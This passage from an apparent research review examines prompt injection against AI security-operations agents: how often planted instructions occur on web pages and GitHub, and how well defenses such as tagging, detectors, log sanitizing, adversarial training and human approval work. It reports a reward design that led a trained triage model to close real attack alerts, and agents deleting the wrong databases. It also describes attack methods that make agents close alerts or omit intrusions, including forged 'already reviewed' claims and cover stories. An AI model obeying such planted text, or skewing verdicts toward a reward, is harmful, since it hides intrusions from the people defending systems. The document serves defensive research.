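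Only Khodayari and colleagues report both how many web pages they searched and how many contained instructions for AI models. They found such instructions on about eight pages in every million. Those pages belonged to just 285 hosts, and the sites' own operators had written 80.6% of the instructions.

Few of these prompts were meant to steal anything. To study motives more widely, Khodayari and colleagues added cases from two search engines for internet-connected devices, which brought the total to 15,387. More than half (8,469) were meant to make the model produce garbage, such as random numbers. Protecting personal or copyrighted material was the aim of 4,093, and exposing automated visitors was the aim of 3,096. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system prompt. The targets were mainly data scrapers and search engines, along with customer-support and hiring systems. The researchers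 have no category for security tools.

These instructions also rarely worked. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. Compliance fell to 0.2–1.1% when the input kept the page's structure.

The search method may explain part of that low rate. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases, such as variations on an order to ignore previous instructions, and then checked the matches. This search finds the crude commands that newer models usually resist but misses cover stories like those of Choi and colleagues. The count is therefore a minimum that omits much of the text most likely to fool a security tool.

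Google's 32% is the relative increase between November 2025 and February 2026 in the number of instructions it classified as malicious. A rise from 25 to 33 would be a 32% increase, as would a rise from 25,000 to 33,000, but the smaller rise could easily be chance. Common Crawl's archives also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that.

Google was not very impressed by what it found. The malicious category included a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete a user's files, but most seemed to be experiments or pranks. Google expects these attacks to increase in both number and quality.

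Unit 42 gives percentages but not the total number of detections. Requests to destroy data made up 14.2% of them, but Unit 42 ranks severity by the attacker's intent rather than the likely outcome. For example, it gives a critical rating to a hidden instruction for the model to delete its database.

Another Unit 42 case, reported in December 2025, is closer to security work. A scam page selling military glasses contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Like an AI malware scanner, an ad reviewer decides what to let through. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such text fooled an ad reviewer in real use.

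Sewani's ten cases include one request for a poem about corn and another to keep mentioning cows. A third tells the model not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest, so the page may be a puzzle. Sewani writes that every case ends in a real-world action, but identifies no AI agent that carried one out. Sewani's list and Unit 42's both include the same website, which hides a request to send $5,000 through PayPal, so adding the two lists would count it twice.

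### Forty-three attacks in 142.7 million items

GitHub is a better place to look for attacks on working agents, because many projects there use AI to sort bug reports and review code from strangers. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but an AI agent receives. It found 43 attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items.

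An AI classifier labeled 1,019 of the final candidates as attacks, but manual review confirmed only 32 of them. The reviewers found another 11 attacks among items that the classifier had put in a different category, which brought the total to 43. The classifier's count was more than 20 times that total.

Of the 43 attacks, 17 were aimed at an agent that sorts incoming reports, five at an agent in an automated build system and two at a code reviewer. The rest were aimed at any AI agent that read them. The most common goal, shared by 19 attacks, was to steal the agent's secrets. Three attacks targeted projects belonging to Elastic, whose products include a SIEM, but they were aimed at the agents that handle Elastic's code, not the SIEM.

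The eight attacks that tried to forge an agent's verdict are the most relevant to a SOC. In one, the attacker told a Microsoft project's triage agent that somebody had already reviewed the report and that the agent must let it pass. Pandey and Bhujang's tests showed that similar text in a log could get an alert closed.

The average of one in 3.3 million is far too low for famous projects, because attackers choose their targets. Nineteen of the attacks targeted projects run by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, received four between March and August 2026. GitHub numbers each project's reports and proposals sequentially, and Gemini CLI's numbers rose by about 7,300 between the first and last of those attacks, so roughly one in 2,000 of its reports and proposals was an attack. No other project in the study received as many attacks, and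 most received none. An average across all companies could similarly understate the risk to a large bank.

In the same study, the monthly number of hidden texts for AI models in new reports and proposals rose from 133 in June 2026 to 452 in September, while attacks fell from 15 to four. Most of the rise came from projects that use hidden comments to coordinate their own agents. The fall is weak evidence that attacks became less common, because one account posted 11 of June's 15 on a single day.

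Some of the attackers may have been researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that security testers often use, although criminals can use them too. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. There were probably more than 43 attacks on GitHub, since the search covered only hidden comments and one of its data sources records only part of GitHub's activity.

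### What researchers demonstrate and what causes harm

These studies count attempts. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) instead collects public reports from January 2025 to October 2026 of AI agents that caused harm or did what an attacker wanted. Of the 199 incidents that met its criteria, 89 were researchers' demonstrations on products already on sale, and 72 caused real-world harm.

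Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 demonstrations, but only two of the 72 harmful incidents. Sixty-two of the harmful incidents involved no attacker, and the agent had made a mistake, such as deleting the wrong database.

The gap is so wide that prompt injection has probably caused less harm so far than the number of demonstrations suggests. But researchers publish an attack because it worked, whereas a company has to notice an incident before it can report it. Companies notice deleted customer records almost immediately, and lost data was the most common harm in the collection (32 of 72), but they may never notice that an agent copied a password to a stranger.

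The collection would also miss a typical attack on a SOC, in which the model leaves an intrusion out of its summary, because Wang and colleagues included an incident only if the agent took an action through a tool. They sorted the incidents into ten settings. Security operations is not one of them, although the settings for enterprise agents and cloud operations could include a security agent.

Incidents involving an attacker rose from 50 in 2025 to 59 in the first ten months of 2026, or from about 4.2 to 5.9 a month. Most were demonstrations, so the increase may reflect more research rather than crime.

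### Surveys and alert counts

Surveys could reveal incidents that companies don't announce, but Darktrace's 2026 survey measures how concerned and how prepared security staff are. Concern is a poor guide to how often attacks happen, because people may worry more after reading about a demonstration, even if no one has attacked them.

A survey of these attacks should ask whether outside text changed the output or actions of a company's AI security tool during the past year, and how the company knew. If it asked more broadly about an "AI security incident", a manager might say yes because an employee had pasted confidential data into a chatbot, or because a criminal had used AI to write a phishing email. The survey should also ask whether the company uses an AI security tool, since a company without one can truthfully report no attacks. Even then, companies that had not noticed a successful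 attack would answer no.

Alert counts, by contrast, include far too much activity that isn't an attack. The security company Intezer reported a 685% rise in AI-related alerts, 94.1% of which were noise. The rise reflects companies' own growing use of AI, so it doesn't show how often attackers targeted AI tools. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) similarly reports that leads (signs of a possible intrusion) triggered by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as leads triggered by people. These agents may belong to attackers, but they may also be employees' coding agents, like those that set off Sophos's rules.

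### Is there a market for injection tools?

If criminals were selling prompt injection tools, attacks could spread quickly among people who can't write their own. Sewani argues that shared wording across several websites suggests "organized tooling". Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the instructions they collected.

But people can use the same wording without buying anything. Malware authors copied FRUITSHELL's comment, and many website owners may likewise have copied the same advice for keeping AI crawlers away.

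There are better hints of automation. Google found one elaborate instruction, written to make AI assistants recommend a business, that seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. The scam page Unit 42 described had numbered and labeled methods for hiding text in its code, which suggests the use of a kit, a checklist or an AI model. Neither Google nor Unit 42 identifies a criminal seller, a price or a buyer.

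Criminals trade in stolen credentials for AI tools, as TeamPCP did. These credentials give buyers direct access, so they may not need prompt injection. The evidence for a market in injection tools is much weaker, and injection prompts may be hard to sell because other criminals can copy them from public web pages.

### Who counts, and what they can't see

Most of these numbers come from companies that sell protection. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint all promote their products in the same publications as their findings. Their commercial interest doesn't make the findings false, and these companies see attacks that nobody else can. But it probably affects which numbers they put in headlines and whether they mention how many customers had no such attack.

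Nakibly and Babo also work for a security company, Radware. Their conclusion that attacks are rare does little to help Radware sell its products, which makes it somewhat easier to believe. They published every finding with the reason for its label, so other researchers can check each of the 43 attacks, which they can't do with CrowdStrike's 90 organizations.

Even someone counting attacks honestly, with full access to a company's telemetry, could miss a successful attack on a triage agent. If planted text causes the agent to close an alert, the record shows a closed alert with a sensible explanation, like thousands of others. The company might discover the intrusion some other way months later. If it had deleted the model's prompts and answers by then, investigators might blame a weak detection rule or a careless analyst.

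Failed attacks are easier to find, so published cases may overrepresent poorly made attacks, as with malware samples.

Companies also have reasons to keep these attacks private. Admitting that an attacker fooled a security tool could embarrass the company and its vendor, and other attackers would learn what works. No one knows how many incidents stay private for these reasons.

### How much can an absence of cases prove?

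A lack of known cases is still some evidence that an attack is rare, and a short calculation shows how strong that evidence is. Suppose investigators examine 300 independent incidents that are representative of all security incidents, and find no attacks on an AI security tool. Suppose also that they would have recognized such an attack.

If the true share of such attacks is p, the chance that 300 incidents contain none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.99%. If the true share were higher, the investigators would have found at least one case more than 95% of the time, so the 95% upper limit is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of incidents gives nearly the same limit.

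If the investigators recognize only a fraction d of these attacks, the chance that an incident contains an attack they recognize is dp, so the upper limit on p becomes 0.99% divided by d.

| Share of attacks that investigators recognize | Upper limit on the true share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 99% |

If d is 1%, finding no attacks in 300 incidents gives investigators almost no information about how common the attacks are. Nobody has measured d for attacks on SOC agents, but it's probably low at companies that don't keep their models' prompts and answers.

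The incidents may not be representative either. When an AI tool wrongly closes an alert, the intrusion may never reach an investigator. If investigators heard about these intrusions only a tenth as often as about others, the upper limit would be about 9%, even if they recognized every attack they examined. If they also recognized only a tenth of those attacks, the limit would be about 52%.

Independence matters too. If 300 companies install the same malicious package, investigators have learned about one attacker's choices, not 300.

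The public record contains far fewer than 300 incidents. None of the ten known attacks on AI tools, their connecting software and security scanners in 2025 and 2026 is known to have affected an AI component of a security product. Even if these ten were a random sample and investigators had missed nothing, the upper limit on the share of such attacks that affect such a component would be 26%.

### Frequency by technique

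The evidence is strongest for methods that work whether or not the victim uses AI. This table starts with techniques that investigators have observed many times and ends with a claim that has no supporting data.

| Technique | What is known about its frequency |
|---|---|
| Logging in with valid credentials and blending into ordinary work | Very common: 82% of CrowdStrike's detections in 2025 involved no malware, though the intruders may not have been trying to fool an AI detector |
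| Breaking into AI platforms, packages and connecting software | Observed repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, with no known victim among AI security agents |
| Putting text for AI analysts into malware | Observed repeatedly, including 84 samples that Fetterman examined; how often it protects malware in real use is unknown |
| Planting instructions on web pages and GitHub | Counted at about eight web pages per million, few of them attempts at theft, and one attack per 3.3 million GitHub items; none identified as aimed at a SOC |
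| Using AI agents to test malware on a private copy of a security product | One well-documented attacker, found by Sophos |
| Planting text in logs or alerts to mislead or take over a security agent | Demonstrated by researchers, but none of the counts identifies a real case |
| Slowly poisoning a detector's baseline | Shown in experiments, with no count of real attacks |
| Using AI to probe a whole security team for months | Asserted by one expert, without a case or a count |

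## Which defenses have been tested and how well they work

Researchers have measured how much several defenses reduce the chance that an attempt to mislead the AI tools in a SOC works, but nobody knows how often attackers try. Some defenses change the text before the model reads it, and others train or instruct the model. A company can also restrict what the model may answer, limit what the agent may do, or have a person approve its actions. Many of the tests used planted text that wasn't tailored to the defense, so a determined attacker could succeed more often than these attacks did.

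### Marking and filtering the text

The simplest defense is to put each log field between tags and tell the model that everything inside them is data. A keyword filter can also delete phrases that often appear in planted instructions. Pandey and Bhujang tested tagging alone, tagging with a keyword filter, and tagging with output restricted to a fixed label or a prewritten sentence.

Average attack success fell from 26.6% without a defense to 17.3%, 13.2% and 11.8% respectively. These averages include fake encoding, which never worked. Without it, the drop is from about 35% to 16%. The results for the two strongest kinds of planted text varied widely:

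| Task and planted text | No defense | Marked fields | Marked, with filter | Marked, with restricted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Advice, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Advice, imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

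Marking the fields worked well against false authority when the model had to choose a label, but hardly helped when it wrote summaries. In summaries, the filter made imitated structure much less successful, but direct overrides worked more often with the filter (15%) than with marked fields alone (5%). The filter may have deleted only the words that made an override look suspicious, though the study didn't test this. These rates cover only malicious entries, so they don't show whether the defenses caused more false alarms.

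A company can also use a detector that checks text for planted instructions before the main model reads it. Shah ran three of these on the 32 attack texts in LogJack. Microsoft's Prompt Shield caught one, Google's Model Armor caught none, and an open-source detector caught one and raised a false alarm on a harmless log. Amazon's product doesn't inspect data that an agent's tools return. The detectors flagged the same texts once Shah removed the log formatting, so the timestamps and service names apparently made the commands look like routine maintenance.

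Pasquini and colleagues got similar results with their false explanations for faults. Microsoft's and Meta's detectors missed every one, and a research detector called DataSentinel missed 85%. Two independent groups have found Microsoft's detector almost useless against text planted in logs, which is good evidence that companies shouldn't rely on a general-purpose detector to catch it.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, compared a wider range of defenses on agents that handle email, travel and banking. These are their results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged over five kinds of fixed planted text:

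| Defense | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks finished under attack | Tasks finished without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | Discards text that a detector flags | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
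| PIGuard | Discards text that a detector flags | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL | Plans the task before reading outside text | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | Trains the model on varied attacks | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

Detectors did better here than on logs, probably because much of the planted text was more obvious. But they also discarded everything around the planted text, so the agents finished fewer tasks. This would do more harm in a SOC, because if the software discards a flagged log entry, the summary will omit the evidence of the intrusion, which may be all the attacker wanted. A SOC should send flagged entries to a person instead.

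### Replacing everything an outsider wrote

The AIOpsShield filter stopped every attack in Pasquini and colleagues' tests. It removes all text that an outsider could have written, whether or not the text looks malicious.

Before the company starts using the agent, AIOpsShield sends requests to the company's application with a unique harmless marker in every field it can change. It then searches the logs for the marker to find where outsiders' text can end up. For each kind of log entry it finds, a language model writes a pattern that separates the outsider's text from the rest. The three demonstration applications needed 84, 12 and 132 of these patterns.

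When the agent later asks for logs, AIOpsShield replaces the outsider's text with a label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that 50 failed logins used one username. People can still read the original logs.

AIOpsShield only slightly reduced the agent's success rate when there was no attack. In 36 runs on ordinary faults, the agent succeeded 18 times without the defense and 17 times with it.

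However, the attack test favored the defense. AIOpsShield looks for vulnerable log fields with the same software that the researchers' attack tool uses to plant text, so it had already searched the places the attack would use. An attacker who found another field could get through. Pasquini and colleagues argue that this is unlikely if the company sets up the defense thoroughly, because the company knows its own source code and the attacker usually doesn't. They also acknowledge that AIOpsShield can't stop an attacker who tampers with one of the agent's tools.

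This defense would be harder to use in a SOC. An agent that repairs software rarely needs to know what a visitor typed, but a security agent often does, because that text may be the attack. If AIOpsShield replaced a web address containing SQL injection with a label, the agent couldn't recognize the attack. The company could run its usual detection rules on the original text and give the agent only the results, but then the agent couldn't spot attacks the rules missed.

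### Telling the model what not to do

Operators can also change the model's instructions. When Shah told the debugging agents to report their findings without making fixes, Llama 3.3 70B still issued the planted command in 30.0% of trials, down from 86.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 1.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 Coder Next in 0.6% each, and the other four models never did.

Under these instructions, Llama issued no dangerous commands on the harmless control logs, down from 44% of the time, but some attacks still worked. A company that doesn't want an agent to run commands can remove the tool for running them, which works on every model.

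Instructions are even weaker protection against cover stories. Canale's models were already instructed to treat every field as untrusted data, but an attacker who could revise the text still got some alerts closed. The Emerging Evaluations Project recommends better instructions but advises companies not to make them the main defense.

### Training on more attacks

Model developers use adversarial training to make agents more resistant to attacks. An automated attack tool writes planted text, and the developers retrain the agent on the examples that work. Intuitively, a tool that finds more attacks should produce a safer agent.

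In November 2026, He and colleagues reported the opposite in three of four comparisons. They used two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. Against Llama-8B, another small open model, the tools were much closer: PISmith collected 1,783 attacks and RL-Hammer 1,671. The researchers retrained each model separately on the two collections made against it, then tried three attack methods that the agents had not seen in training. The table shows how many of 40 tasks the most successful method hijacked:

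| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, imitation of correct behavior | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct behavior | 6 | 5 |

Only the first row shows a large difference, and with 40 tasks even that could be chance. The other three rows show differences of one or two tasks. The experiment also compares two trained agents, so it doesn't show that adversarial training is worse than no training. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates are higher than they would be for typical tasks.

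He et al. suspect that the larger collections contained many versions of a few tricks, such as telling the agent that it has already finished the user's task. Both attack tools are designed to vary their output, but they measure differences in wording, so a tool can reword one trick thousands of times. An agent trained on such a collection learns to resist little besides those few tricks.

The paper's own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding a new kind of trick. Its collection for Qwen3-4B was the largest of the three, at 8,299 attacks, and training on it produced the most resistant agents. Attackers hijacked eight tasks after reinforcement learning and one after imitation. A large collection is therefore not harmful in itself.

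The complete PIPETTE method also held up fairly well against attackers who could revise their text about 250 times per task. The success rate of the stronger of two such attacks fell from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B. The attacking model was small, so a stronger one might succeed more often. The study did not test any security tools. False explanations for evidence may also be harder to train against than instructions to do a different task.

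Training can also make a triage model worse without any planted text. Canale trained a small model to sort alerts, first on correct examples and then with reinforcement learning. When tested on types of attack it had not seen in training, the model wrongly closed 36% of the attack alerts after one round of examples. All six reinforcement learning runs raised that rate, to between 43% and 86%, while a second round of examples reduced it to 13%.

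The reward may explain why. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing a real attack. It earned 0.5 points for sending a real attack to a person and nothing for sending a false alarm. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, and sending it to a person earns 0.5p, so closing earns more when p is below 0.4. A model that thought an alert had a 30% chance of being an attack would earn more by closing it, although few security teams would want it to. Canale presents this explanation as a hypothesis, and a larger penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results.

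### Does restricting the output help?

Two studies seem to disagree about how well restricting output works as a defense. In Nakajima's test of a forensic agent, a structured task with a fixed JSON format reduced the attack success rate to 0% for three models and 12% for the fourth. In Pandey and Bhujang's test with restricted output, text that claimed false authority still got 33% of malicious entries labeled benign.

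Pandey and Bhujang used only gpt-4o-mini, which Nakajima did not test. But the choice of model doesn't seem to be the main difference between the studies, because most of the models Nakajima tested often failed with less structured requests.

Nakajima's requests also differed in much more than format. In the JSON request, Nakajima told the agent to work in two steps and listed signs of an intrusion to look for, such as odd file locations. The most casual request was for a quick look and a one-sentence impression. The JSON request also included a sample answer that marked the computer as suspicious and gave reasons. A model that copied the sample would have reported a threat every time, and Nakajima gives no false alarm rate that would rule this out. The experiment shows that the structured request worked as a whole, but not that the JSON format was responsible.

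The planted text may matter most. Nakajima planted an order to reply with a particular sentence saying the agent had found no threat. That sentence didn't fit the required format, so a model couldn't obey the order and also follow the format. Pandey and Bhujang's attacker asked for the label "benign", which was one of the permitted answers. An attacker who guessed Nakajima's format could ask the agent to set the "suspicious" field to false, but nobody has tested whether that would work.

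Two of Pandey and Bhujang's setups differ only in whether they restrict the output, which allows a cleaner comparison. The restriction reduced the success of imitated structure in summaries from 75% to 38%, but with false authority it raised the share of malicious entries labeled benign from 15% to 33%. Pandey and Bhujang point out that the keyword filter can weaken a false claim before the model reads it, whereas an output restriction acts too late. This could explain why restricted output did worse than the filter, but not why it did worse than marked fields alone. A model that has to choose from a short list may answer "benign" when it is unsure, but they didn't test this.

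Limiting a model to a list of answers seems useful when it would otherwise write freely, because it has fewer ways to omit an attack or understate it. The model can still choose the wrong answer.

Combining several defenses can work better than using one. Karanjai and colleagues combined input filtering, stronger instructions and output checks, which cut successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attempts still succeeded. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.916⁸).

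### Permissions, actions and verdicts

Limiting an agent's permissions can protect a system even when the model doesn't recognize an attack. If the agent has no tool for changing the firewall, planted text can't make it do so. Engineers call this least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its job requires.

*'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, recommends that agents that read logs or alerts be unable to change anything. It also recommends a separate account for every agent. If an agent uses an employee's credentials, investigators may be unable to tell which of them made a change.

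Shah suggests checking each command with ordinary software. The software would let the agent read data freely, block shell commands and changes to account permissions, and ask a person about other changes. Shah expects this to stop most of LogJack's attacks but does not test it.

CaMeL applies a similar idea to the agent's plan. One model writes the plan from the user's request alone, and a second model without tools reads the outside data. Planted text can't add a step to a plan that already exists. But the next step in a security investigation often depends on what the last search found, so a fixed plan would suit routine checks better than open-ended investigations.

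Read-only access protects only against harmful actions. Nakajima's forensic agent showed that a restricted role doesn't prevent hidden evidence or false leads. The agent's job is to read evidence and report on it, so no access control can remove that ability without making the agent useless.

A company can limit the effect of a model's verdict with a fixed policy outside the model, as Canale did. The detectors gave each alert a risk score from 0 to 1, and any alert at 0.9 or above went to analysts without the model seeing it. The model could close a lower-scoring alert only if it was at least 90% confident. The risk limit applies whatever the attacker writes in the log, as does a fixed ceiling on a detector's baseline.

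In three simulations, the detectors found 127 attacks. The policy sent 102 of them to analysts regardless of Gemini 4's output, leaving 25 that depended on it. The model removed none of those 25 from the analysts' queue, and it reduced false alarms from 17.8 a day to 5.8. In three new simulations, it removed four of 23. Canale also let an attacker revise cover stories for seven attacks. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert twice, but other alerts about the same attacks stayed open. With only seven cases, the attacker's true success rate could still be as high as about 35%.

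The confidence rule was less reliable than the risk limit. Canale's small trained models output a confidence of 90% for every answer, so the rule never stopped them from closing an alert.

The policy also can't help with attacks the detectors miss. The system found only 14 of 81 attacks of types that Canale had not used to tune the detection rules.

### What human approval costs

Approval prevents a harmful action only if the person has time to check it and enough information to notice the problem. Canale's simulation gives some idea of the price:

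| | Automatic containment | A person reviews every alert |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 17 | 32 |
| Median time to containment | 8.9 minutes | 28.7 minutes |
| Reviews per day | 6 | 76 |

Human review contained nearly twice as many attacks as the automatic system but took three times as long. CrowdStrike found that criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to reach a second computer, so a team this slow would often be too late. If each review took ten minutes, the 76 daily reviews would take almost 13 hours. About two of the automatic system's 16 daily actions affected legitimate activity. The simulation had unusually many attacks, so its figures are better for comparing the two methods than for planning staffing.

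A company can limit approval requests to actions where a mistake would be serious. IANS suggests asking for approval before changes to DNS records, security certificates and domain registration. Legitimate changes to these are rare, so a delay does little harm. Isolating one laptop is easier to undo. Canale would automate only actions like this, where confidence is high and a mistake would do limited damage.

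False verdicts are harder for human reviewers to catch. Nakajima asks reviewers to check whether an agent's answer follows the required format, contains suspicious commands, or goes outside the task. A well-formatted report that wrongly lists an infected computer as clean would pass all three checks. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to look at the original evidence, which takes much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

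One compromise is to recheck a random sample of the alerts the AI closes. If a team rechecks 10% of them, it has a 10% chance of examining any particular mistake. If an intrusion produced ten wrongly closed alerts, the team would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of rechecking at least one, though perhaps not before the intruder had finished.

### Should companies use these agents at all?

The AI Now Institute says governments must reconsider using AI agents for cyber defense, especially in national security and critical infrastructure. It argues that the models cannot reliably separate data from instructions, and it believes nobody can fix this with current designs. It expects limits on the agents' autonomy to reduce the risk but not remove it. It also doubts that human oversight can remove the remaining risk, because people tend to trust a machine's answer and grow tired of approval requests.

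This case is strongest for a system such as a power grid, where one successful attack could do enormous damage and an attacker can try many times. Friendly Fire supports it with a working attack on two leading products during a security review. Tests of defenses also support it, since some attacks usually still worked against even the better ones.

AI Now's claims go further than this evidence, though. It says commonly deployed mitigations will fail against its attack, but its published experiment tested only the products' own safeguards. It also advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data if the agent's output informs security decisions. That would rule out almost every use in a SOC, including a read-only summarizer whose mistakes a person could still correct.

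IANS and the Emerging Evaluations Project would keep the agents but limit them. Jessica Hebenstreit, one of IANS's experts, says "we're not ready for a fully autonomous SOC", and the firm advises separating reading from acting. The Emerging Evaluations Project successfully attacked a summarizer but still considers the benefits of AI summaries real.

The best argument for this position is that the alternative also misses attacks. In many organizations, nearly half of alerts go unexamined, and intruders can spread before an analyst opens the first one. A fallible agent could help if it reads alerts that would otherwise go unread and can't close the most serious ones. In Canale's new simulations, the model removed most of the false alarms that reached it, but also removed four of the 128 attacks the detectors had found.

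That is still a simulation, and neither side has compared real security teams with and without an agent during an attack. Such a test would need to include planted text and count the intrusions each team missed, because the number of alerts a team closes is a poor measure of its safety.

Both sides oppose letting an agent read outsiders' text and then freely change important systems. They disagree mainly about agents that only advise. AI Now's caution is reasonable for a well-staffed team protecting critical infrastructure, because people there may already read most of the serious alerts, so an agent has less to add. A small company with nobody to read its alerts has more to gain. But the Emerging Evaluations Project warns that small teams also have fewer people to check the AI's work, and often give it the small batches of logs in which planted text worked best.
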